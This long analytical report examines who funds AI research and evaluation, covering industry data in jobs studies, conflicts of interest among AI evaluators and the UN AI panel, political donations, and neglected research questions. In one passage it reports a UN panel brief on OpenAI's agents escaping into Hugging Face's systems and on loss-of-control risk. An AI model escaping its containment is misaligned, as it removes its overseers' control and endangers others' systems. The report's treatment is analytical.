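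Stanford, Google and Anthropic also all measure exposure with scores from the same 2024 study, which Mishkin co-wrote with three others while at OpenAI. The version that Stanford and Google use relies on ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Stanford also uses Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations. If either measure is wrong, several studies could be wrong in the same way, whoever paid for them. That risk is a good reason to keep funding work that doesn't start from an AI company's data. EIG's main results use a different measure.

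Ownership of the data also determines who can check the results. SIEPR's reviewers could update EIG's study because the survey is public and EIG had shared its code. Nobody can do the same with the Stanford study unless ADP agrees. The main trends are available on the Canaries Dashboard, which was launched with Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Chandar, who benefits from the arrangement, has signed a letter to the Labor Department about this. He wants good public data for everyone, "not just those of us with industry partnerships". Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the Yale researchers also called for usage data from all the leading AI companies, including records of business use.

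Even with all those records, researchers would be comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't. To avoid this, Chandar has proposed that an AI company offer discounts to randomly chosen firms, so that researchers could compare later hiring at those firms with hiring at firms that got no offer. The experiment would ideally have started when the first business products came out and run for years. Only an AI company could run it, and the company would be paying to find out whether its own product reduces employment.

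## Are groups funded by AI wealth independent of the AI industry?

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, to assess its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of all four but pointed out that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. If companies keep such promises, a few small organisations will see things that no outside economist or journalist can, and governments will have to decide how far to trust those organisations.

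METR takes no money from AI companies. But some donors to similar groups made their fortunes in technology, sometimes by investing in AI, and some of the groups' staff used to work for AI companies. An evaluator could therefore depend on the industry even if AI companies don't pay it.

### From investor to evaluator

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of company ties in social media research, has made the most detailed case against calling these groups independent. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing of AI. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which set up organisations that claim to be independent evaluators. Staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism,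 a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where giving does the most good.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley has been a policy adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at Georgetown's CSET and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman doubts that anyone would call the inspectors independent if the companies in the same arrangement were BP and Shell.

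The comparison is fair but limited. A map of ties doesn't show how much money passed along each one, or whether that money changed any assessment. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that it does. His argument is about the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it. He also allows for exceptions among the twelve, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

### What the evaluators promise

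The AI Evaluator Forum set out its own standard in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under this standard, evaluators should be "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Rob Reich, the critic of big philanthropy.

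All three minimum conditions are about the companies. An investor can therefore fund an evaluator through a charity, the arrangement Bak-Coleman objects to, without breaking any of them. Only the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest might cover that arrangement.

The letter recommends a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which the Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, so evaluators are writing the rules for evaluators. Many professions do this, but it is a reason to read the rules closely. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, did so and found several gaps:

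- The employment question covers only staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time as they evaluate it. The journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.
- The rule against control applies to the company under evaluation and not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now assess OpenAI. Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could carry on. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
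- An evaluator may hope that the company will invite it back, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this.
- Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without anyone disclosing them.

Bak-Coleman's cases are more mixed than the rules. While METR was assessing Anthropic ahead of Anthropic's share sale, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to a badly drafted question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR had told readers more than the checklist required.

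He also names Tom Cunningham, who worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, his former employer. The checklist with that report doesn't mention his old job. Under a 48-month rule, Cunningham would have to declare it until September 2029. He should declare it, but it is hard to guess which way the tie would bias him, given how critical he was of OpenAI when he left.

METR has a stricter test. Its staff list every potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment, and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who had read all of this would "have materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better question than whether the staff feel unbiased, since nearly everyone does. But METR's own staff have to guess the answer. They could find out by giving the same assessment to two groups of readers, showing only one group the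 list of ties, and comparing how much each group trusts it.

The job talks with Anthropic would probably fail the test if that evaluator had played a large part, and might pass if the part was small. The test as Bak-Coleman quotes it covers only staff, but he extends it to donors. That seems reasonable, because an outsider would want to know about both.

METR's funding is fairly independent of the AI industry. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, so no single fortune obviously dominates. They also include Schmidt Sciences, whose founder used to run Google, and METR has worked with Google DeepMind on risk assessments. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens".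 This is a gift in kind, though testing a model seems to require using it.

### The UN panel

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists 40 experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. On September 25, 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the supposedly independent panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it has assessed. *Byline Times*, a British outlet that campaigns against oligarchs and media monopolies, ran the story in a column called "The Dangers of Big Tech".

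According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias but does not prove it. Four days before the article, the UN Scientific Panel on AI had released a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents, according to its summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). On this occasion, the panel did not favour OpenAI, even if the company's early backers had wanted it to.

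The panel's rules are easier to criticise. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observed in July that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts, and did not explain how it manages its members' interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces this to the founding resolution, which left working methods undefined because governments could not agree on them. For the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a meeting of all member states sets the conflict-of-interest rules.

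The UN's AI panel includes interests other than donors with AI shares. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, told AFP that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of reported links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

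Public money can create the same problem. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that the British government gave Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because Bengio chaired a report the government had commissioned. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British funding programme and leads a project that the programme pays for. Kahl complains that although officials may manage each role properly, there is no evidence that anyone checks the roles together.

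### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs fellowships and grants that place reporters in newsrooms. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, that allies of Anthropic back Tarbell and other organisations that warn about AI's possible harms (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, September 17).

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a public database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in grants to the center from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89 percent of the money, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, provided 8 percent. Tarbell therefore depends far more on one donor than METR does.

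The claim that the donors are Anthropic's "allies" and pay for coverage to help it is an inference. The most elaborate version comes from Kevin Bass, a critic who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. According to Bass (2026), the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures, where its value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass argues that METR and Tarbell both depend on this money, and that one promotes the problem to the public while the other promotes the solution.

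If the figures are right, the interest is real. But Bass goes much too far when he claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR does not accept Anthropic's money, and it names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient among its supporters, although it also credits "many others" and receives money from pooled funds. His argument fits Tarbell better, but he would still need evidence that a donor or the centre had shaped a story, such as an email about a draft or a fellowship that ended after critical coverage of Anthropic.

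Such evidence matters more as Tarbell grows. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grants under the $10 million programme are $480,000 for a podcast at the US public broadcaster NPR and another $250,000 for NPR itself.

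One group, the Secure AI Project, did answer similar charges in an earlier Washington Examiner article, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The group supports state AI laws, and its head spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. A spokesman replied that the group works with legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails. That may be true, but it doesn't address who funds the group, which doesn't publish a list of its donors.

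### The case for the funded groups

Defenders of these groups point out that some donors have given up their stakes, a reply Bak-Coleman expected. A donor who moves shares into a foundation can no longer get richer from them, which removes the crudest motive. But until the foundation sells the shares, its budget still rises and falls with their price. According to Bass's figures, Good Ventures could give away about fifteen times as much from its Anthropic stock as it could have 16 months earlier, and its grantees presumably know this. The defence therefore works well for a foundation that has sold its AI shares, but only partly for one that has kept them.

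The groups also publish things that hurt the companies. On November 18, just before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has had grants from Open Philanthropy, joined a public statement against the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. It is very hard to see how that serves Anthropic's shareholders. However, the centre was acting as a campaigner. A harsh assessment from an evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission to return next year would be stronger evidence of independence, because the evaluator has more to lose.

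Experts are also scarce, and the people who best understand how a frontier AI company works have often worked at one. When the UN was designing its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended letting up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. The shortage justifies letting such people take part, but it doesn't justify leaving their ties out of a checklist, because a panel loses no expertise when a member declares a former job. Bak-Coleman cites a reasonable compromise from American heart specialists' guideline panels, where members with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

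The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund paid for by the companies. That would be unlikely to satisfy Bak-Coleman. METR's accounts of its funding suggest that there are alternatives to company money. Besides its British government funding, it has a small contract with the European AI Office and grants from foundations much older than the AI boom. Nobody has shown, however, that such funders would pay for the whole field.

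### Too soft or too alarmist?

The critics agree that the money is a problem, but they disagree about its effects. Bak-Coleman fears that evaluators will go easy on the companies. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a critique from the right, compares the evaluators to what it calls the censorship industry, a class of partisan experts who exaggerate danger to become overseers. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (regulatory capture is when a company gets rules that suit it). Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* calls warnings about human extinction "free advertising" for the industry, because they make its products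 sound powerful.

These claims can't all be true of the same group on the same question. They also risk becoming impossible to refute if critics can call a mild report soft and a harsh one advertising. The UN panel's brief on OpenAI, for example, embarrassed the company, which is evidence against softness, but it also warned that humans may lose control of AI, which someone worried about alarmism would expect.

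Comparing assessments would help more than examining single documents. Suppose reviewers scored assessments of several models from 0 to 10 for how dangerous they made each model sound, without knowing who wrote them. Assessments by groups with AI-linked donors average 4 for Anthropic's models and 7 for OpenAI's. Those by groups without such donors average 5 and 6 for the same models. Both sets average 5.5 overall, so the first is neither softer nor more alarmist. But its gap between the two companies is 3 points instead of 1, which would suggest favouritism towards Anthropic. If the first set had averaged 7 and 8, it would have seemed alarmist about both companies, and at 3 and 4 it would have seemed soft on both.

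Scores like these can't show which set of groups is right. To find out, researchers would need to collect dated forecasts from the groups, such as the chance of a serious incident within a year, and later check whose were more accurate. They could also check whether groups change their conclusions about the companies after a foundation that funds them sells its AI shares. If they do, the shares probably mattered. If not, a selection effect is more likely.

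A clean comparison group is hard to find. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, an obvious candidate, has given money to METR.

### Money for elections

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies and their leading executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some recipients are super PACs, and others are "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without revealing their donors. The Campaign Legal Center is not neutral, since it wants to end unlimited election spending, but the donations are a matter of record.

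That is about seven times the total Manifund lists for Tarbell since 2022. The donors are openly trying to elect candidates who support their preferred policies, whereas with a research grant, outsiders have to work out whether the money changed a finding.

The donors don't all want the same policies, either. Pigman reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Anthropic made a major donation to a political group that competes with one OpenAI backs. The Campaign Legal Center's description of a single "Big AI" therefore leaves out much of the conflict between these companies. Anthropic's political spending supports Sacks's view that it wants particular rules, but it is little evidence about whether METR's measurements are accurate.

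People on both sides blur the distinction between political donations and research funding. A report from the Bull Moose Project says that a network around Coefficient has given more than $611 million, a total that combines gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's article about the report deceptive. The total is of little use for working out how much AI wealth pays for research, because it includes both donations to Senate candidates and salaries for people who test models.

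## Which questions get too little analysis?

Companies and donors influence research partly by choosing which topics to fund, so their choices probably leave some questions with hardly anyone studying them. Researchers look for these gaps by counting the publications on each subject, comparing research agendas with finished work, or asking decision-makers what they needed to know and couldn't find out. Each method can miss a real gap or suggest one that doesn't exist.

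### Counting publications

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant count. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. A language model classified 1,178 of the papers as safety or reliability research. The team wanted to know how much of the work was deployment-stage research, which examines how AI systems behave and affect people once in real use.

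They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. They divided credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so a paper with two OpenAI employees among its four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 67 company papers and 217 academic papers addressed these subjects, or 4 percent of the companies' output on generative AI and 6 percent of the universities'. Only six company papers and 16 academic ones concerned AI's influence on people's behaviour and related problems. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

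The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16 percent against 12. But they concentrated on testing models and on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), and most of that work happens before release.

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on commercial incentives, a preoccupation with catastrophic risk, and outsiders' lack of data on real use. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't sell chatbots and did only slightly better. Lack of data probably matters more for them. The study came from the AI Disclosures Project, one of the critical institutes, which wants companies to open their records to researchers. The Sloan Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Patrick J.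 McGovern Foundation supported it.

The keyword search counted papers that have little to do with risk, since only 18 percent of those that matched a finance word were about safety or reliability. It would also miss a study of lonely chatbot users unless the title or abstract included a word such as "addictive". The count excludes think tanks and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its tests, and it wasn't designed to cover economics. It is decent evidence of what eleven leading institutions published on the technology, but weak evidence of how much anyone knows about a topic such as AI and household debt.

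*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same imbalance in almost the same words, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. Two other papers from 2026 do contain new counts.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned cognitive or mental health. Two of those were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that both problems have received considerable attention elsewhere in academia and in the media. Psychologists would rarely publish at these technical conferences, so the gap in technical AI research may not extend to psychology.

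*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of papers to 6.4 percent, overtaking research on AI ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But the model had to put each paper in a single category, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. A paper about discrimination would normally go under ethics even if its authors called it safety research, so the definitions produced part of the difference between the two fields.

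Even an accurate count of papers can mislead about how well a subject is served. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on the moral status and rights of robots with research on reducing bias in AI. The two fields had similar numbers of publications (9,694 and 8,769), but bias research had nearly three times as many grants and more than six times as many policy documents.

Better screening helps with some of these problems. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), which had 93,684 records, also examined 500 that its keyword search would have excluded, to learn what the search was missing. But screening can't establish how much research a subject needs. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026), a count of 6,839 publications on AI and music, acknowledges that its indicators measure attention, not what society wants.

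### Comparing agendas with finished work

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine Grand Challenges. The sixteen studies from the NBER conference of the same month are the obvious finished work to compare them with. Sorted by subject, thirteen of the studies fit the list:

| Grand Challenge | Closest studies in the NBER volume |
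|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI as "genius on demand"; how to measure an AI economy |
| Innovation | Bottlenecks in research; AI's effect on scientific method |
| Income distribution | Wages in the long run; taxes when wages shrink |
| Decision-making power | Whether AI makes central planning efficient |
| Geoeconomics | Countries that import AI |
| Information flows | Whether AI weakens the supply of original information |
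| Safety risks | How much to spend on preventing catastrophe |
| Human well-being | Meaning without work; AI that helps people choose |
| Transition dynamics | Which workers can adapt |

Every Grand Challenge has at least one study, but most of the sixteen are models or frameworks. The government of Kenya couldn't learn what is happening in Nairobi from a model of AI-importing countries. The other three studies concern AI agents as economic actors, the boundaries of firms, and how firms reorganise. Three groups of economists each wrote a chapter on one of these topics, but none is a Grand Challenge in its own right.

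In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suppose that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that too many people who expect this treat alignment as the only problem. They also list AI-enabled dictatorship, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and damage to society's ability to work out what is true. They don't think people can leave all of these problems to an aligned superintelligence, because some will arrive before it does and some solutions will no longer be available by then. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will come out ahead.

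Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy* lists questions for the community worried about catastrophic risk. Neither author had held a research job in AI governance, and the choice of questions reflects Barnard's priorities. Their most useful criticism, which recurs throughout the list, is that the field has many case studies and proposals but few statistical estimates of whether anything works.

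Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think few people take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the obstacles to that change. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Enthusiasts ignore the trials and sceptics only mention them, while Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make testing faster. They also call resilience, society's ability to cope with harm from AI, the most neglected defence. They give no count to support these claims, which they made while launching STABL, a nonprofit that will work on such questions.

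When several agendas mention the same gap, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because some agendas borrow questions from others. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, says that some of its open questions are AI-generated or copied from other agendas, including the Grand Challenges. Barnard and Robertson also drew on other people's lists. Agreement is stronger evidence when it is between MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect explosive change, and Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to slow it down.

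### Asking decision-makers

Officials can usually name the evidence they lacked for a decision they have already faced. For example, the US Labor Department knows it lacks company data on jobs. Officials are less likely to notice that evidence is missing for a decision they haven't yet had to make. A finance minister who has never considered a collapse in wage tax revenue won't complain that nobody has researched it. Some politicians may also ask for more data to put off a decision.

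There seems to be no systematic survey of what governments needed to know about AI and couldn't find out. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, surveyed 386 experts, and the vast majority said society needs a coordinated effort to build resilience. That supports Kapoor and colleagues, but experts are often the ones who would do this work. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) takes a more indirect approach, comparing the parts of the economy that federal documents cover with those that experts consider most vulnerable. This can reveal a subject that officials have overlooked, though a government may know a great deal about a subject without mentioning it in a document about AI.

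Five gaps have support from more than one of these methods or from agendas with different starting points.

### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton wrote the NBER chapter on countries that import AI. In their model, workers in such a country can lose their jobs to AI and then be hurt again by the high prices a powerful foreign supplier charges for it.

A simplified example shows why the price matters. Suppose a company in a country without an AI industry pays its staff $10 million a year, and a foreign supplier offers a system that does the same work for $9 million. If the company switches, it saves $1 million and sends $9 million abroad, while its staff lose $10 million in wages. The country is poorer unless those people earn at least $9 million in other work. If competition had pushed the price down to $2 million, they would need to earn only $2 million.

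*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) examines how unevenly frontier AI exposes national economies, and Schmidt Sciences has paid for trials in several African countries. But no evidence on jobs and prices in these countries comes close to the American payroll data. Research on AI's physical infrastructure has a similar gap. *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026) finds that this research concentrates on major economies and neglects the regions where many indirect effects occur, although the paper's source database may miss work in other languages.

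Development economists are the natural people to fill this gap, but they mostly haven't. The blogger olihanney explains why in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*. Many of them retreated, for good reasons, from the grand theories of earlier generations and came to rely on randomised trials. Researchers can use a trial to test what happens when some villages get a chatbot, but not what a technological revolution does to whole countries. Economists who speculate about that instead risk being completely wrong in public, which could hurt their chances of tenure.

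The people who wrote the agendas also have little professional reason to start here. Barnard and Robertson ask about regulation in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and give China its own section, but they mention the rest of the world mainly in passing. Ajay Agrawal, who wrote the Grand Challenges with two others, discloses on the NBER site that he sits on the board of Genpact, an outsourcing company with a large workforce in India. He presumably knows more than most economists about how AI affects outsourced work, and he also has a stake in it.

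### How firms reorganise work

Aaron Chatterji of OpenAI and two co-authors wrote the NBER study of how firms reorganise. They expect firms to have fewer layers of management once any start-up can buy expert-level intelligence. Firms with better data, relationships or physical assets would then have the advantage. Companies selling AI have done or funded much of the early work on this question, including Anthropic's study of its own staff and Microsoft's fellowships on "frontier firms".

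Few researchers have followed ordinary employers, such as a hospital or a regional insurer, from the year before they adopted AI until several years afterwards. Barnard and Robertson ask for a similar historical study of how long earlier general-purpose technologies took to speed up scientific progress. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly organisations change. If they are right, forecasts of unemployment depend on a process that researchers have barely observed.

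Employers are the main reason for this gap. A company that is deciding which jobs to cut has nothing to gain by letting an economist watch, and could face trouble with staff or a union if the economist's notes became public. Statistical agencies could require answers, but they mostly ask firms whether they use AI, not who now does which tasks. Lack of access to data therefore contributes to this gap too, but AI companies couldn't close it even if they opened all their records.

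### Public finance if wages shrink

A government that gets half its revenue from a flat tax on wages would lose a tenth of its revenue if total wages fell by 20 percent, probably at a time when more people needed its help. Pascual Restrepo models a much more extreme case in his chapter of the NBER volume. In his model, wages eventually converge on the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Labour's share of national income approaches zero even though some people still have jobs, so a government couldn't finance itself by taxing wages.

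Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have gone furthest in working out how governments could keep raising revenue as AI advances. They propose shifting taxes from wages to consumption first, and then to autonomous AI systems themselves. In their model, the right tax rate on AI depends on how much people value future consumption compared with consumption today, not on how productive the AI is. They also argue for preserving governments' capacity to raise money in a piece for a second collection, described in McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*, so the argument in both places comes from the same team.

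Governments would need much more detail than this, including how much of their own revenue is at risk, how fast it could fall, and how to tax an AI system that runs in another country. The last problem is worst for countries that import AI.

Finance ministries have the tax records and the expertise, but they mostly forecast only a few years ahead and assume the economy will keep its present structure. A ministry that published a scenario in which wages collapse would also risk newspapers reporting it as a prediction. So a few academics and people with AI money have done the work on such scenarios. Korinek, one of those academics, now works at Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to fund tests of new taxes. Nobody has shown that either connection to the industry has biased the research, but it is odd to leave the study of how to tax AI companies to their employees and shareholders, who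 have a financial interest in the answer.

### Relationships and public debate

In the NBER volume, Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet describe how AI could damage public debate while making information easier to find. A newspaper pays reporters to find a story, and a chatbot summarises it for people who then don't buy the newspaper. The newspaper then employs fewer reporters, so the chatbot has less to summarise. In the extreme case, which they call "informational collapse", hardly anyone produces original information. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list "epistemic disruption" among their challenges, though they hope AI could help people reason together.

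Betsey Stevenson's chapter compares a future with little work to the experience of women who found new purposes after machines took over much of the housework. AI companies have begun to fund research on teenagers and users' wellbeing.

Researchers have much less evidence from studies that follow the same people over several years and measure their friendships, skills or beliefs. On the political effects, Barnard and Robertson raise more basic questions. They ask for good examples of misinformation causing an important breakdown in a democracy, and they ask why false messages on WhatsApp seem to matter more in India than in rich democracies. Without knowing how much harm misinformation already does, it is hard to say how much worse AI could make things.

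Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why technical researchers neglect cognitive and mental health:

- Existing laws push companies towards other problems, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- A company has little financial reason to encourage people to use its product less.
- A threat or an obscene image is easy to recognise, while a gradual loss of skill isn't.
- Researchers can test a model for insults one answer at a time, but dependence may only be visible across months of conversations. Academics who need publications choose the easier project.
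- Universities have followed the AI industry's choice of topics.

They describe this list as largely their own perception. The difficulty of measurement seems the strongest reason these questions get too little analysis, because it would apply even to a researcher with no stake in the companies' profits. It also explains why waiting for volunteers hasn't worked. A study of this kind needs a funder willing to wait five years for its first important result, and no government department has friendship or public reasoning as its main responsibility.

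### Resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. In phone fraud that uses cloned voices, for example, a voice-cloning company could refuse to copy a voice without permission, a bank could call customers back before moving their money, and an insurer could compensate victims. Only the company's refusal depends on controlling who can use the technology.

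This approach has existed for some years, and governments have long worked on defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, so it is hard to defend calling resilience as a whole "most neglected". The gap is clearer in evidence on which protections work. Barnard and Robertson knew of no statistical estimate of how much a new regulator or a voluntary standard reduces accidents on average. They concede that the data are poor and that there have been few natural experiments, in which similar industries happen to get different rules. But without such estimates, governments that choose a voluntary standard over a law are guessing how that choice will affect accidents.

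No single institution is clearly responsible for resilience, because the work is split among banks, hospitals, election offices, insurers and many others. Each can study its own part, but none has a strong reason to study how the parts could fail together. When a defence succeeds, the harm doesn't happen, so it is also hard to publish a paper about the success or win an election with it.

### Would mixed teams do better?

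Many of these gaps involve economics, but some people worried about AI risk think the economics of transformative AI is overrated. They argue that economists tend to assume the future will resemble the past and have mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. They think political scientists and historians of coups have more to offer on who will hold power, and that it is too late to spend years building a new branch of economics. They would prefer projects that treat economics as one perspective among several. A related objection is that economics matters only if AI transforms the economy without killing everyone or ending scarcity.

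The related objection is weak, because someone who gave that middle case only a one-in-five chance should still want good tax policy for it, and a few dozen economists cost very little by comparison. The complaint about narrowness is stronger, and the economists partly agree with it. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) stressed work across disciplines in an early draft of their agenda, and the final version appeared in a computing journal. But the sixteen studies came from an economics conference.

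Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* presents an agenda of "sociotechnical grand challenges", backed by a 23-member coalition from different regions, sectors and political camps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has offered prize money for answers to his own questions. But agreeing on a list of questions is easier than spending three years on a joint study, and there are now more lists than studies of some of the questions on them.

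Different research gaps need different teams. Economists can do most of the work on public finance alone, and working within one specialised field is probably the quickest way to get it done. They would need psychologists from the start to study chatbots and friendship, and people who have run a hospital or an election to study resilience. Career incentives discourage such mixed teams, because a young researcher who joins one may end up with a paper that counts for little in either discipline. Funders who want these teams may therefore have to pay for the jobs as well as the project.

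## How do independent writers and researchers make a living?

Some of the most widely read analysis of AI comes from newsletters and podcasts that one person started. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed Anthropic's stock market filing, usually publishes five posts a week on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. His weekly update covers new products, everyday harms and benefits, and the risk of catastrophe, subjects that a university would divide among several departments.

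This speed makes mistakes more likely. Mowshowitz warns that he can't check every fact and often corrects posts after publishing them. He relies on readers to report mistakes that an academic economist's colleagues and referees might catch before publication.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, published over 150 newsletter editions and a hundred shows in 2025. Its *Our Year in Review* argues that think tanks are slow because their funders expect long reports and small events, so fellows often write shorter pieces in their own time. ChinaTalk had 65,000 subscribers, while Brookings and two other large think tanks had about 200,000 each after two decades of building their lists. Subscriber numbers measure reach, though, and newsletter writers often need other people's long reports to summarise.

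A writer without an institution can also question how others frame a problem. Kathryn Anne Edwards is a labour economist who left research and now mainly writes a Bloomberg column and hosts a podcast. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she asks whether a government would act differently if AI eliminated 7.5 million jobs instead of 7 million. If not, she sees no reason to wait for a better count before fixing unemployment insurance. She also thinks a weak labour market explains almost all of young workers' trouble. She would need data like ADP's payroll records to prove that, but not to make her case about unemployment insurance.

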